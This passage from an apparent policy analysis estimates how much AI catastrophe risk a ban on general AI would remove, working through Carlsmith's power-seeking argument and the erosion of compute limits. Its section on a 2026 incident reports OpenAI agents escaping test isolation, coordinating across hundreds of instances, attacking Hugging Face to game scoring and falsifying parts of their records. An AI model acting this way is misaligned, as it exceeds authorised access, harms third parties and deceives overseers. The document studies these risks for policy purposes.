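| Other scenarios | 25% | Unknown | 25–75% | Most have no published description |

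Part of each range comes from differences between versions of the ban. For misuse and easy-to-measure goals, the low figures apply to a freeze and the high figures to a rollback, because a freeze would leave today's general models available to a would-be poisoner or a careless company. A ban only on superintelligence could remove less risk than even the low figures, since general models would keep improving.

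With the survey's weights, the low estimate of the overall risk reduction is 0.15 × (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) + 0.25 × 0.25, or 42%. The high estimate is 73%. The "other" row contributes the most to this 31-point gap, at 12.5 points. Research on war or misuse would not settle that part of the gap, because nobody knows what most of the "other" scenarios are.

### How the fraction changes with the reader's view

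The same coverage estimates give very different results for people who locate the risk in different places:

| Where the risk lies | Low headline reduction | High headline reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% takeover, the rest spread evenly | 83% | 96% |
| Mean answers in the 2020 survey | 42% | 73% |
| Split from the 2025 Delphi panel | 39% | 63% |
| 20% on each of this report's five sources | 34% | 62% |
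| 70% war, the rest spread evenly | 22% | 45% |

In the first row, the two takeover scenarios (a single superintelligence and several influence-seeking AIs) have 45% each. In the fourth row, takeover has the average coverage of those two scenarios, and easy-to-measure goals count as gradual loss of influence. For the Delphi panel, weapons and cyberattacks have the average coverage of war and misuse. At least one respondent in 2020 roughly held the view in the last row.

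Someone who attributes nearly all the risk to takeover can therefore expect a ban with full compliance to remove more than four fifths of it, while someone who spreads the risk evenly can expect it to remove between about a third and three fifths. Their estimates could differ this much even if they agreed completely on what narrow systems can do. Moving from the top row to the bottom changes the result by 51 to 61 percentage points, whereas moving from the low to the high coverage estimates changes it by 13 to 31. For most readers, deciding how to divide the risk among sources will matter more than refining the estimate for any one source.

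The 80% implied by LEAP's comparison of rapid and slow progress is higher than the figure in every row except the first, possibly because LEAP's experts see general AI as a cause of war and misuse as well as takeover, so that slow progress would reduce all three. Some of them wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. If they are right, the coverage figures for war and misuse are too low. But slow progress would also hold back specialist military and biological systems, which a narrow-only regime would allow, so the comparison probably overstates how much risk the ban would remove.

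### How much weight the numbers can bear

Seventy-five people is a small sample, and they worked at organisations that already took AI risk seriously or had an interest in the subject. Selection can change such estimates a lot. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. Even a survey of the whole field has this problem if only a tenth of the people reply. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* remarks that people who found the subject silly may not have replied to earlier surveys.

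Selection bias probably distorts estimates of total risk more than the shares assigned to each source. A person who thinks AI is harmless might still say that if it did cause a catastrophe, war would be the most likely route. But the shares could be biased too, because several organisations in the 2020 survey, including MIRI, had worked on misalignment for years and would attract people who worry about it.

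The survey by Clarke and colleagues is also six years old. In it, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. Researchers might well have raised it since, now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. That would move the average toward the top row of the table.

The scenarios in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also overlap. An AI that gains control by provoking a war, for example, could count as takeover or as war. One of the survey's authors conceded the overlap in the LessWrong discussion and said that readers should treat the results only as signposts. If respondents counted 10 points of AI-provoked wars like this as war, and a ban would prevent them, moving those points to takeover would raise the headline reduction by 7 or 8 points.

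Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey. He objected that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That justifies asking for a total risk estimate, but van Erven's objection still applies to any attempt to infer a ban's effect from the total. A ban reduces risk by blocking particular mechanisms, so an estimate from a respondent who has none in mind doesn't show how much risk the ban would remove.

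More answers of the same sort would not help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an attempt to ask 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The result matches the researchers' latest median, but the models probably learned it from published polls, so it is not independent confirmation.

Experts' estimates of the total risk also differ too widely for a survey average to reconcile them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero. Field, who cites both in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, he also found two camps: people who see AI as a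 controllable tool and give low probabilities of catastrophe, and people who see it as an agent that may escape control and give high ones.

How much risk people see in total is therefore probably linked to how they divide it by source. Someone who regards AI as a tool has little reason to expect a takeover, so most of the risk they see must come from how people use it. If such a person sees a 1% risk, spread evenly over the five sources, a ban with full compliance would remove 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. For someone who sees a 20% risk, 90% of it from takeover, the same ban would remove 17 to 19 points, roughly 30 to 50 times as much.

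## Which steps of the AI takeover argument a ban blocks

A ban on general AI removes the most risk for people who expect an AI takeover, because a takeover seems to need the broad ability that the ban forbids. We can check this by asking which steps of the takeover argument fail when every legal system is narrow. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lays out the argument in six premises and gives a probability for each.

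### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it uses a model of the world to choose actions that further its objectives.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to predict what would happen if it gained more computing power, or if it stopped people from switching it off.

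Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Because power helps with almost any objective, an APS system whose objective differs from what its designers intended may try to gain money, computers or influence, and may resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all of them apply to the period up to 2070.

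| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | What the ban changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | Little, though limits on computing and research could delay them |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Most: building them becomes a crime |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Nothing directly |
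| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Nothing, once someone has broken the ban |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Unclear, since it depends on the world's defences |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not give new probabilities for the premises in his note on the change. He describes his numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit all six premises.

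### Which premises narrowness defeats

The ban works mainly through the second premise. Governments can't make general agents less useful, but they can punish people who build them. The later premises apply only if someone builds one anyway, and in that case most of the argument is as strong as before. A ban does not make an unsafe system easier to align, except through what safety researchers learn in the meantime.

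Of the three APS properties, narrowness would rule out only strategic awareness, and it may not rule out even that if developers start from a general model. Carlsmith deliberately did not require an APS system to be generally intelligent, so a specialist hacking program could have advanced capability in his sense. AlphaGo and self-driving cars already plan, but they lack strategic awareness. AlphaGo, for example, models nothing beyond the board. Carlsmith notes that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its own situation. A company could turn a language model into a hacking program and sell it as a specialist, but the program might still have a good model of who operates it and how they could shut it down.

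### Putting breakout into the product

To estimate what the ban achieves, we can replace the 80% for incentives with the chance that someone builds APS systems despite the ban. If the chance of such a breakout is 30%, the product becomes:

0.65 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 1.9%

The ban would cut takeover risk by 62.5%, from about 5% to about 2%. The other five premises cancel out of the comparison, so the fraction removed is 1 − b/p, where p is the chance that people would build APS systems without a ban and b is the chance that they would build them despite one.

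The 80% for incentives looks low now that companies compete to sell AI agents, and the 65% for feasibility looks low too. If we set both to 100%, the total risk without a ban is 9.9%, close to Carlsmith's revised estimate. If the chance of breakout is 30%, a ban lowers that risk to 3.0%, a 70% reduction.

The 30% chance of breakout may be too optimistic. It amounts to about 0.8% a year through 2070. At 2% a year, the rate in the earlier worked example for takeover, the chance would be 59% by 2070. With Carlsmith's original figures, that leaves a 3.8% risk of takeover, so the ban would remove only about a quarter of the risk.

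The substitution also assumes that a breakout leaves the later premises unchanged. Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to be the first to use risky systems, and anyone who breaks an international ban is probably less responsible than average. If this raised the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 85%, the remaining risk would be 2.5% instead of 1.9%. The fifth premise could become more or less likely, depending on how well countries without general AI could fight a general AI system.

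Subtracting a ban's benefit from Carlsmith's 5% would also count a little of that benefit twice. His probabilities for the fourth and fifth premises already allow for governments that react to early accidents, and he mentions large-scale bans on certain automated systems as one possible reaction. The risk in a world certain never to adopt a ban would therefore be somewhat higher than 5%.

### Drexler's case for specialised services

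Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that the second premise is false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work instead. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the full case for this. Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", a large set of systems that each perform bounded tasks, such as translating a text or designing a component. People who needed a new ability would use one of these services to develop a system for it, so the set as a whole could eventually do anything an AGI could. No single system would have to master every task or pursue goals of its own, and Drexler concludes that AGI agents "offer no compelling value".

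He explains rapid AI progress in the same way. Specialised tools speed up AI research, which yields better tools, and the cycle repeats without any program rewriting itself. He also argues that competition gives organisations little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that people could easily disrupt collusion between AI systems.

If Drexler is right, people would give up little under a ban and would have less reason to break it. But the ban would also prevent less, because fewer people would have built dangerous agents without one. If p is 40% instead of 80%, a ban with a 30% chance of breakout (b) removes only a quarter of the takeover risk, though b should also be lower if agents are not worth much.

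However, the world Drexler describes goes beyond what a narrow-only regime would allow. His services are superintelligent as a group, and they reach that level by automating AI research, which proposals such as *A Narrow Path* would forbid. He expects that if dangerous agents emerge, superintelligent services will already exist to help contain them. Under a ban, those services would not be available to help contain an illegal agent.

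Drexler warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* similarly argues that anyone who can build an aligned general system from tools can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

A tool AI gives answers for people to act on, whereas an agent AI acts by itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a world of only tool AIs would not last because agent AIs would outcompete tool AIs.

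The first reason to remove people from decisions is economic. As AI gets faster, the person who checks its work becomes the main source of delay. Suppose a program needs nine minutes to prepare a decision and a manager needs one minute to approve it. Removing the manager makes the process 11% faster. If the program becomes 100 times faster, removing the manager makes the process 12 times faster. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing humans made mistakes.

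Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult outside sources gets more from the same resources. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

Gwern's economic argument suggests that legal specialists would become more autonomous, which is dangerous in fields such as hacking and weapons, but it does not show that they would become general. A trading program without a human supervisor can still only trade. Some of the actions on Gwern's list are also harmless in themselves, since a program that picks its own training examples gains no power over anyone. Carlsmith comes closer to making the case for generality, suggesting that the cheapest way to automate many different jobs may be to train one system that can learn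 almost any of them and specialise it afterwards.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers want. One example it gives is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. But o1 is a general language model, so the example doesn't show that a protein-folding program would start making plans if its developers trained it to be more effective.

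Laws could restrain the market that Gwern describes. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. If he is right, both p and b are high, because a ban would prevent more if agents are very useful, and companies and governments would also gain more by breaking it.

### Whether narrow systems could take over together

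A specialist system with strategic awareness might kill huge numbers of people by itself. Carlsmith's examples are a system that hacks into computers and copies itself onto them, one that designs a new virus, and one that controls automated weapons. To take permanent control, however, an AI would also have to keep electricity and computers running, outwit governments and respond to whatever people tried next. A program that can only hack would run into problems outside its field, and its human opponents would not be limited to one field.

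Several narrow systems could be combined so that each supplies abilities the others lack. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with four separate programs. One generates business plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four pursues the company's long-term earnings, but together they form a strategically aware planner. Aguirre's conditions for composite systems might permit such a combination. Inspectors who tested each program separately would miss the danger, so regulators would have to classify the assembled system.

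The company in this example built its planner deliberately. Carlsmith also thinks specialised systems could begin to act like an agent through interactions nobody anticipated. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding this as a subject for further study, and neither gives a probability for it.

Interacting systems can also do harm without a planner, even by accident. Gwern mentions navigation apps that make traffic worse for everyone by sending each driver along the fastest route. He also mentions the trading firm Knight Capital as a case of software losing money faster than people can find the fault.

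Carlsmith doubts that such failures would end in disempowerment because a system that does not seek power can only do harm with the power it already has. It will not resist being stopped, so people should be able to notice the problem and correct it. This argument is convincing for a trading program but less so for a network of specialist systems that runs a country's electricity or food supply, because people might be unable to switch it off without causing a disaster. But such a failure would be an infrastructure accident or a gradual loss of human influence, and a ban on general AI would do little to prevent either. Takeover in the strict sense still seems to need a planner, so an estimate of coverage above 90% is reasonable if the ban treats combined systems as general, and a lower one if it does not.

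### What the Hugging Face incident adds

General agents have already gone far beyond what their developer authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls isolating them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main cause was an unreleased OpenAI research model.

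METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

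METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks, although Fortune (2026) had written earlier, in July, that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs of trouble, with agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warnings.

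METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The incident gives some support to Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents went beyond their tasks, even though OpenAI had strong reasons to want them not to. But the agents were seeking a test score rather than lasting power, and the damage was far below $1 trillion. The incident is weak evidence for the fifth premise, because an attack on one company by agents with reduced safeguards is far from the defeat of all humanity.

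The incident is better evidence that generality matters. The agents combined hacking with research into how the test worked, and divided the work among hundreds of participants. A specialist hacking program might have broken into the same systems, but it could hardly have organised the campaign. The incident also counts against Drexler's view that people can easily disrupt collusion, though many of these agents ran on the same models and had the same goal, and a varied set of specialist services would have less in common.

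Of the three versions of the ban, only a rollback would remove models like these. A rule limited to public releases would not have covered the main model.

### If takeover was never likely

Sceptics reject earlier steps of the takeover argument, before a ban becomes relevant. An essay in Persuasion, replying to a call by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI for a treaty to ban superintelligence, makes three objections. The first is that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so it makes little sense to say that machines will soon exceed ours. The second is that programs have helped to write programs for decades, and self-improvement levels off, as nearly every real process does. The third is that the idea that AI systems will develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity is "preposterous".

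The first two objections do little to weaken Carlsmith's version, because he defines capability by performance at particular tasks and his argument does not depend on runaway self-improvement. The third objection matters more, because his third and fourth premises fail if AI systems reliably pursue what their designers intend. The Hugging Face agents' behavior is a partial answer to this objection. They pursued a passing score without inventing a new purpose, but they used means that OpenAI had tried to prevent, and Carlsmith's argument requires only that kind of mismatch.

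The Persuasion author also thinks AI has become easier to understand because users can now read a chatbot's reasoning. METR's investigators did learn a great deal from the agents' written reasoning, but they also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so the record is not fully reliable.

A sceptic who thinks alignment is fairly easy could give the third premise 2% instead of 40%. Takeover risk is then 0.26% without a ban and 0.10% with one, assuming a 30% chance of breakout. The ban still removes 62.5% of takeover risk, but that is 0.16 percentage points, compared with 3.2 on Carlsmith's figures.

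Suppose other sources of AI risk add 3 percentage points in both cases, and the ban removes 0.75 of those points after allowing for breakouts. The ban would then remove 49% of total AI risk on Carlsmith's figures and 28% on the sceptic's. A 28% reduction may still not persuade the sceptic to support a ban, since the Persuasion article predicts that advanced AI will help against pandemics, asteroids and climate change.

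## How specialist systems could become general

A takeover needs broad ability, so a ban on general AI protects against one only while the legal systems stay narrow. They could stop being narrow without anyone openly breaking the rules. A company might sell a specialist product that runs on a general model, keep adding functions to a narrow system, or connect several specialists until together they can do almost any task. Specialists in programming could also help researchers find more efficient ways to train AI, until a training run within the legal limit produces a prohibited kind of system.

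### Broad training under a narrow label

Developers usually make a specialist language model by giving a general model further training in one subject. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) includes among its examples a theorem prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a cybersecurity model built on Meta's Llama. The paper also notes that the best systems in mathematics and coding know about Roman history and home cooking. Customers may use a specialist product for only one job, but it still contains the general model.

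The MIRI draft leaves room for products like these. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above their limit of 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, so the draft doesn't try to stop people using them, but it caps further training of any older model at 10^23 FLOP. Training within that cap may still improve a model substantially. The first reasoning models came from this kind of extra training, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, credits them with roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests.

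One reason to start with a general model is that it can serve many products. Another may be that some narrow skills are very hard to learn in isolation. Michaud and colleagues tested the second possibility with an artificial puzzle. Each example was a string of 64 zeros and ones, plus a few control bits that indicated which positions counted. The network had to output whether the number of ones in those positions was odd or even. Four simple versions of the puzzle used four positions each, and a composite version used all 16 together.

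The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple and composite versions, and 27 of them mastered the composite one within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite version alone did. This is probably because a network trained on both versions first works out the answer for each group of four and then combines the four answers, so it never has to learn the 16-position problem directly.

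Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived", and they don't know how strong the effect is in real fields. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, can manage without a vast library of text. Where domain data are enough, a ban on general AI would barely hinder specialist systems, and their developers couldn't claim to need broad training. In fields that work more like the puzzle, regulators would have to permit broad training or do without some of the specialist systems the ban is meant to preserve.

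### Whether developers can remove breadth afterwards

A developer could also train a broad network and then cut out what the product doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate groups of puzzles, then tried to keep only the skill at one group by deleting the neurons that mattered least to it. In many networks, a little retraining brought back part of the unwanted skill, because the two skills shared neurons. How much came back depended heavily on the network's random starting point.

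The researchers had more success when they gave the networks extra training on the wanted puzzle, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons toward zero. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill, however many or few neurons they deleted. So it is possible to make a network narrow, at least if it is very small.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues removed parts of a Llama model with about a billion parameters and retrained the rest to predict Python code. This took less data than training a new model of the same size or teaching one to imitate a larger model. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model has no separate Python section to keep. The researchers also didn't check what else the smaller models could still do. Gradient routing, a method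 they attribute to Cloud and colleagues, might help by steering different kinds of knowledge into different parts of a network during training, so that developers can delete some of them later.

Michaud and colleagues connect these results to an open question about why general models can do so many things. The models may have learned many separate skills, in which case developers should be able to extract strong specialists. They may instead rely on one unified ability, in which case narrow systems might never match general ones. Either answer is a problem for a ban, because people can recombine skills that are separable, and if skills are not separable, specialists will lag behind general systems and companies will have a strong reason to keep their systems general.

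### Widening a product and joining specialists

A specialist system can also broaden through updates that each look harmless. Suppose a licensed medical product handles ten kinds of task, and its maker may add 10% more each quarter without a new review. If the maker does so every quarter, the product will handle nearly 100 kinds after six years. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every update with the version it first licensed, but would then have to refuse small improvements that users want.

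Joined specialists are harder to regulate because their breadth may come from the connections between them. Like Carlsmith's automated chief executive, a joined system needs something to divide a goal into tasks, choose a specialist for each and combine the results. A language model is the obvious candidate, and today's language models would stay legal under a freeze, though not under a rollback. Under a freeze, a company could therefore have an old general model direct a team of new, superhuman specialists. The combined system would be broader than any of the specialists and more capable than any general model on the market when the freeze began.

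Phil Trammell, in a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that even millions of automated researchers could make slow progress if nobody can divide, coordinate and recombine their work well. He is writing about automated AI research, but a company that tried to build general ability out of specialist systems would face the same difficulty.

### Whether a superhuman coding system is narrow

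Programming is the hardest boundary case because code can carry out almost anything a computer can do. A superhuman coding system looks narrow in that its only output is code, but a narrow system must also be unable to take on arbitrary tasks. The coding system could write pricing software for a customer who wanted insurance prices, or an attack for a criminal who wanted a way into a bank's network. It would also need to understand these requests, which takes some knowledge of insurance or banking.

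Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes narrow AI as needing retraining for each new task. This would hardly limit a superhuman coding system, which could write the program to train a second model for the new task. Under the MIRI draft, that training would need no approval if it used less than 10^22 FLOP.

The greater danger is that such a system could improve AI itself. So far, today's general models provide only modest evidence of this. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending over $10,000 on preliminary runs with AI agents, METR put the agents' "expenditure horizon" at between zero and $3,000. Spending $3,000 on human programmers would buy about a 1% improvement. Outside competitions,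 Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI interprets this increase as a sign that AI is helping, but it does not measure how much faster AI research is going.

A much stronger coding system might start a feedback loop by automating AI research. Whether the loop would accelerate depends on the returns to software research, which equal 1 if doubling all the research done so far also doubles the efficiency of AI training. Progress would keep accelerating if the returns were above 1 and fade if they were below it. Epoch AI's guide reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Its author, Anson Ho, doubts that progress would explode, because many improvements seem to need ever larger training runs. He still gives about a 15% chance that automated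 research would make training 100,000 times more efficient in a single year. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, such a gain would let a legal training run match what takes 10^29 FLOP today.

For the purposes of a ban, a superhuman coding system is therefore not narrow. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different definition, which counts any system, however specialised, as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Regulators could still allow tools that complete a line of code, translate between programming languages or check a program against its specification. The ban would apply roughly from the point where a system can plan and run machine-learning experiments by itself.

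A system specialized in mathematics is easier to exempt from the ban if it produces only formal proofs. AI research depends heavily on experiments, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so a proof system would speed up only part of that research. The system should lose its exemption if its developers also let it write and run code.

### How to measure generality

The simplest measure of a system's generality is a broad exam. A regulator would give the system tasks from many fields, most of them unrelated to its purpose, and count the fields in which it reaches a minimum standard. The spread of scores also helps to distinguish general systems from narrow ones. A chess program would score very high in chess and fail everywhere else, while a general model's scores should differ by only a few points. On Epoch AI's indices, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, 164 in software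 engineering and 166 overall, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software engineering and 164 overall.

A developer could pass a test for general ability by training a product to refuse or fail tasks outside its field. The ability would remain in the weights, and a customer with access to them might restore it with a little further training. The developer could also submit each part of a combined system separately, so that every part passes.

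Inspectors could instead train a copy of a system's weights in an unrelated field and compare the computing it needs with what an untrained network needs. If a product for reading X-rays reached a passing standard in contract law with 1% of the computing, it would have general ability, whatever its customers use it for. Michaud and colleagues used similar logic in their recovery tests. They retrained their cut-down networks for only 1,000 steps, too few to learn the composite puzzle from scratch, so a network that recovered must have kept some of the relevant machinery.

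This test is harder to cheat, but a developer who knew the chosen fields could make the weights resist training in them, so inspectors would have to keep the fields secret and change them often. Inspectors could also examine the system's training code and data. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft requires developers to hand over all training code and give supervised access to all data, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run. It is difficult to pass off a huge collection of general text as X-ray data. But a rule against broad data would also block genuinely specialist systems that need it, as the networks in the puzzle experiment did.

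No test of breadth would show how dangerous a system is. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that nobody can yet translate their results into a level of risk.

### How a fixed training limit erodes

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, and chose a limit on training compute only as a substitute. That limit weakens as training methods improve. On a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, though both took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The draft would allow training runs of that size with approval.

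Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would take 10^24 × g^t FLOP today. It matches a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the limit and about the size of the largest known runs of 2025, after

t = ln 500 / ln g years.

Estimates of g range from about 3 to 10. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3, but from the falling price of running models. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6. Ho's own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that g is between 2 and 50.

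The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and finds 16× by one method of averaging and 60× by another. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Later models could match those two with far less computing partly because those two had used so much. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6× when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

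| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source | A 10^24 run matches 5 × 10^26 after | A 10^22 run matches 5 × 10^26 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 13.2 years | 23 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, lower figure | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
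| 60 times | MIRI, higher figure | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

The last column covers training runs that nobody would monitor. With threefold progress each year, a week of training on 16 H100s would match one of the largest runs of 2025 in less than ten years.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, governments would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP to offset 5.7 years of progress. 16 H100s can reach that lower limit in a day and a half, so governments would have to find and monitor much smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the executive council agrees to extend it, which either the United States or China could veto.

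Erosion would probably be slower under a ban than these historical rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team retrained small models with particular innovations removed and could explain a gain of less than 10 times. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as training runs grow, so if runs stop growing, most of that progress stops too.

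These experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating to 100,000 times as much computing. The experiments also leave out most of the benefit of better data, which Ho thinks is a large part of recent progress. Developers can make some of that data with existing models. In an early example, researchers trained a small language model called DistilBERT to imitate a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the computing. Imitation alone doesn't make a model more capable than the one it imitates, so it would undermine a rollback more than a freeze. Soon after a rollback removed today's general models, developers could train small imitations of them within the training limit.

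### What research restrictions must achieve

The MIRI draft's research restrictions are meant to stop this erosion. Scher and colleagues worry about both steady progress and sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. They also want to be able to restrict entirely different approaches to AI that might need few chips.

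The draft would restrict research on better methods for training general systems, ways to spread one training run over many small sites, and the design of faster AI chips. An international office would either ban each type of research or allow it under monitoring.

To keep a training run of 10^24 FLOP from matching one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for 20 years, efficiency must grow by no more than about 36% a year. This target is demanding because, on a logarithmic scale, that growth is 72% slower than tripling each year and 87% slower than growing tenfold each year.

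Limits on chips would help with part of this. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past advances took a great deal of computing to develop and test. However, the same team's *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found gains of up to 3.5 times from innovations that work at any scale. Many innovations also need few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep twice that many unmonitored.

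The restrictions must therefore reach people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues suggest regular interviews, checks on where former AI researchers work, and auditors inside organisations whose work is close to what is banned. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. It seems feasible for two determined governments to track the company researchers, but a useful idea could come from either group, and tracking the conference attendees would be much more intrusive.

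The list of approved methods for runs above 10^22 FLOP may be the most effective provision, because a new discovery would not make legal runs of that size more powerful until officials added it to the list. If officials added few methods, the ban would still weaken, mainly through smaller runs and illegal ones.

The draft's exceptions for specific applications are a weak point. It lets officials approve training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. If broad training improves those systems, their developers will ask to use it and will have a good argument. Methods that specialists develop for their own fields may also work for general models.

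Barnett (2026) expects that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can do the research. Whether the other restrictions can last therefore depends on how a ban treats coding systems.

### The yearly chance of breakout through legal systems

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this chance. Barnett argues that governments would have no reliable warning before they passed a point of no return, because nobody knows how much efficiency progress would be too much or how capable a system would be too capable. A rough calculation can still show what the chance depends on.

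Suppose that, with today's methods, a general system dangerous enough to count as a breakout would take between 500 and 5 million times the 10^24 limit, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely. The range starts at 500 because models of about that size already exist and have not caused a catastrophe. The upper end is a guess. Suppose also that someone trains the most capable system the limit allows and inspectors fail to stop it.

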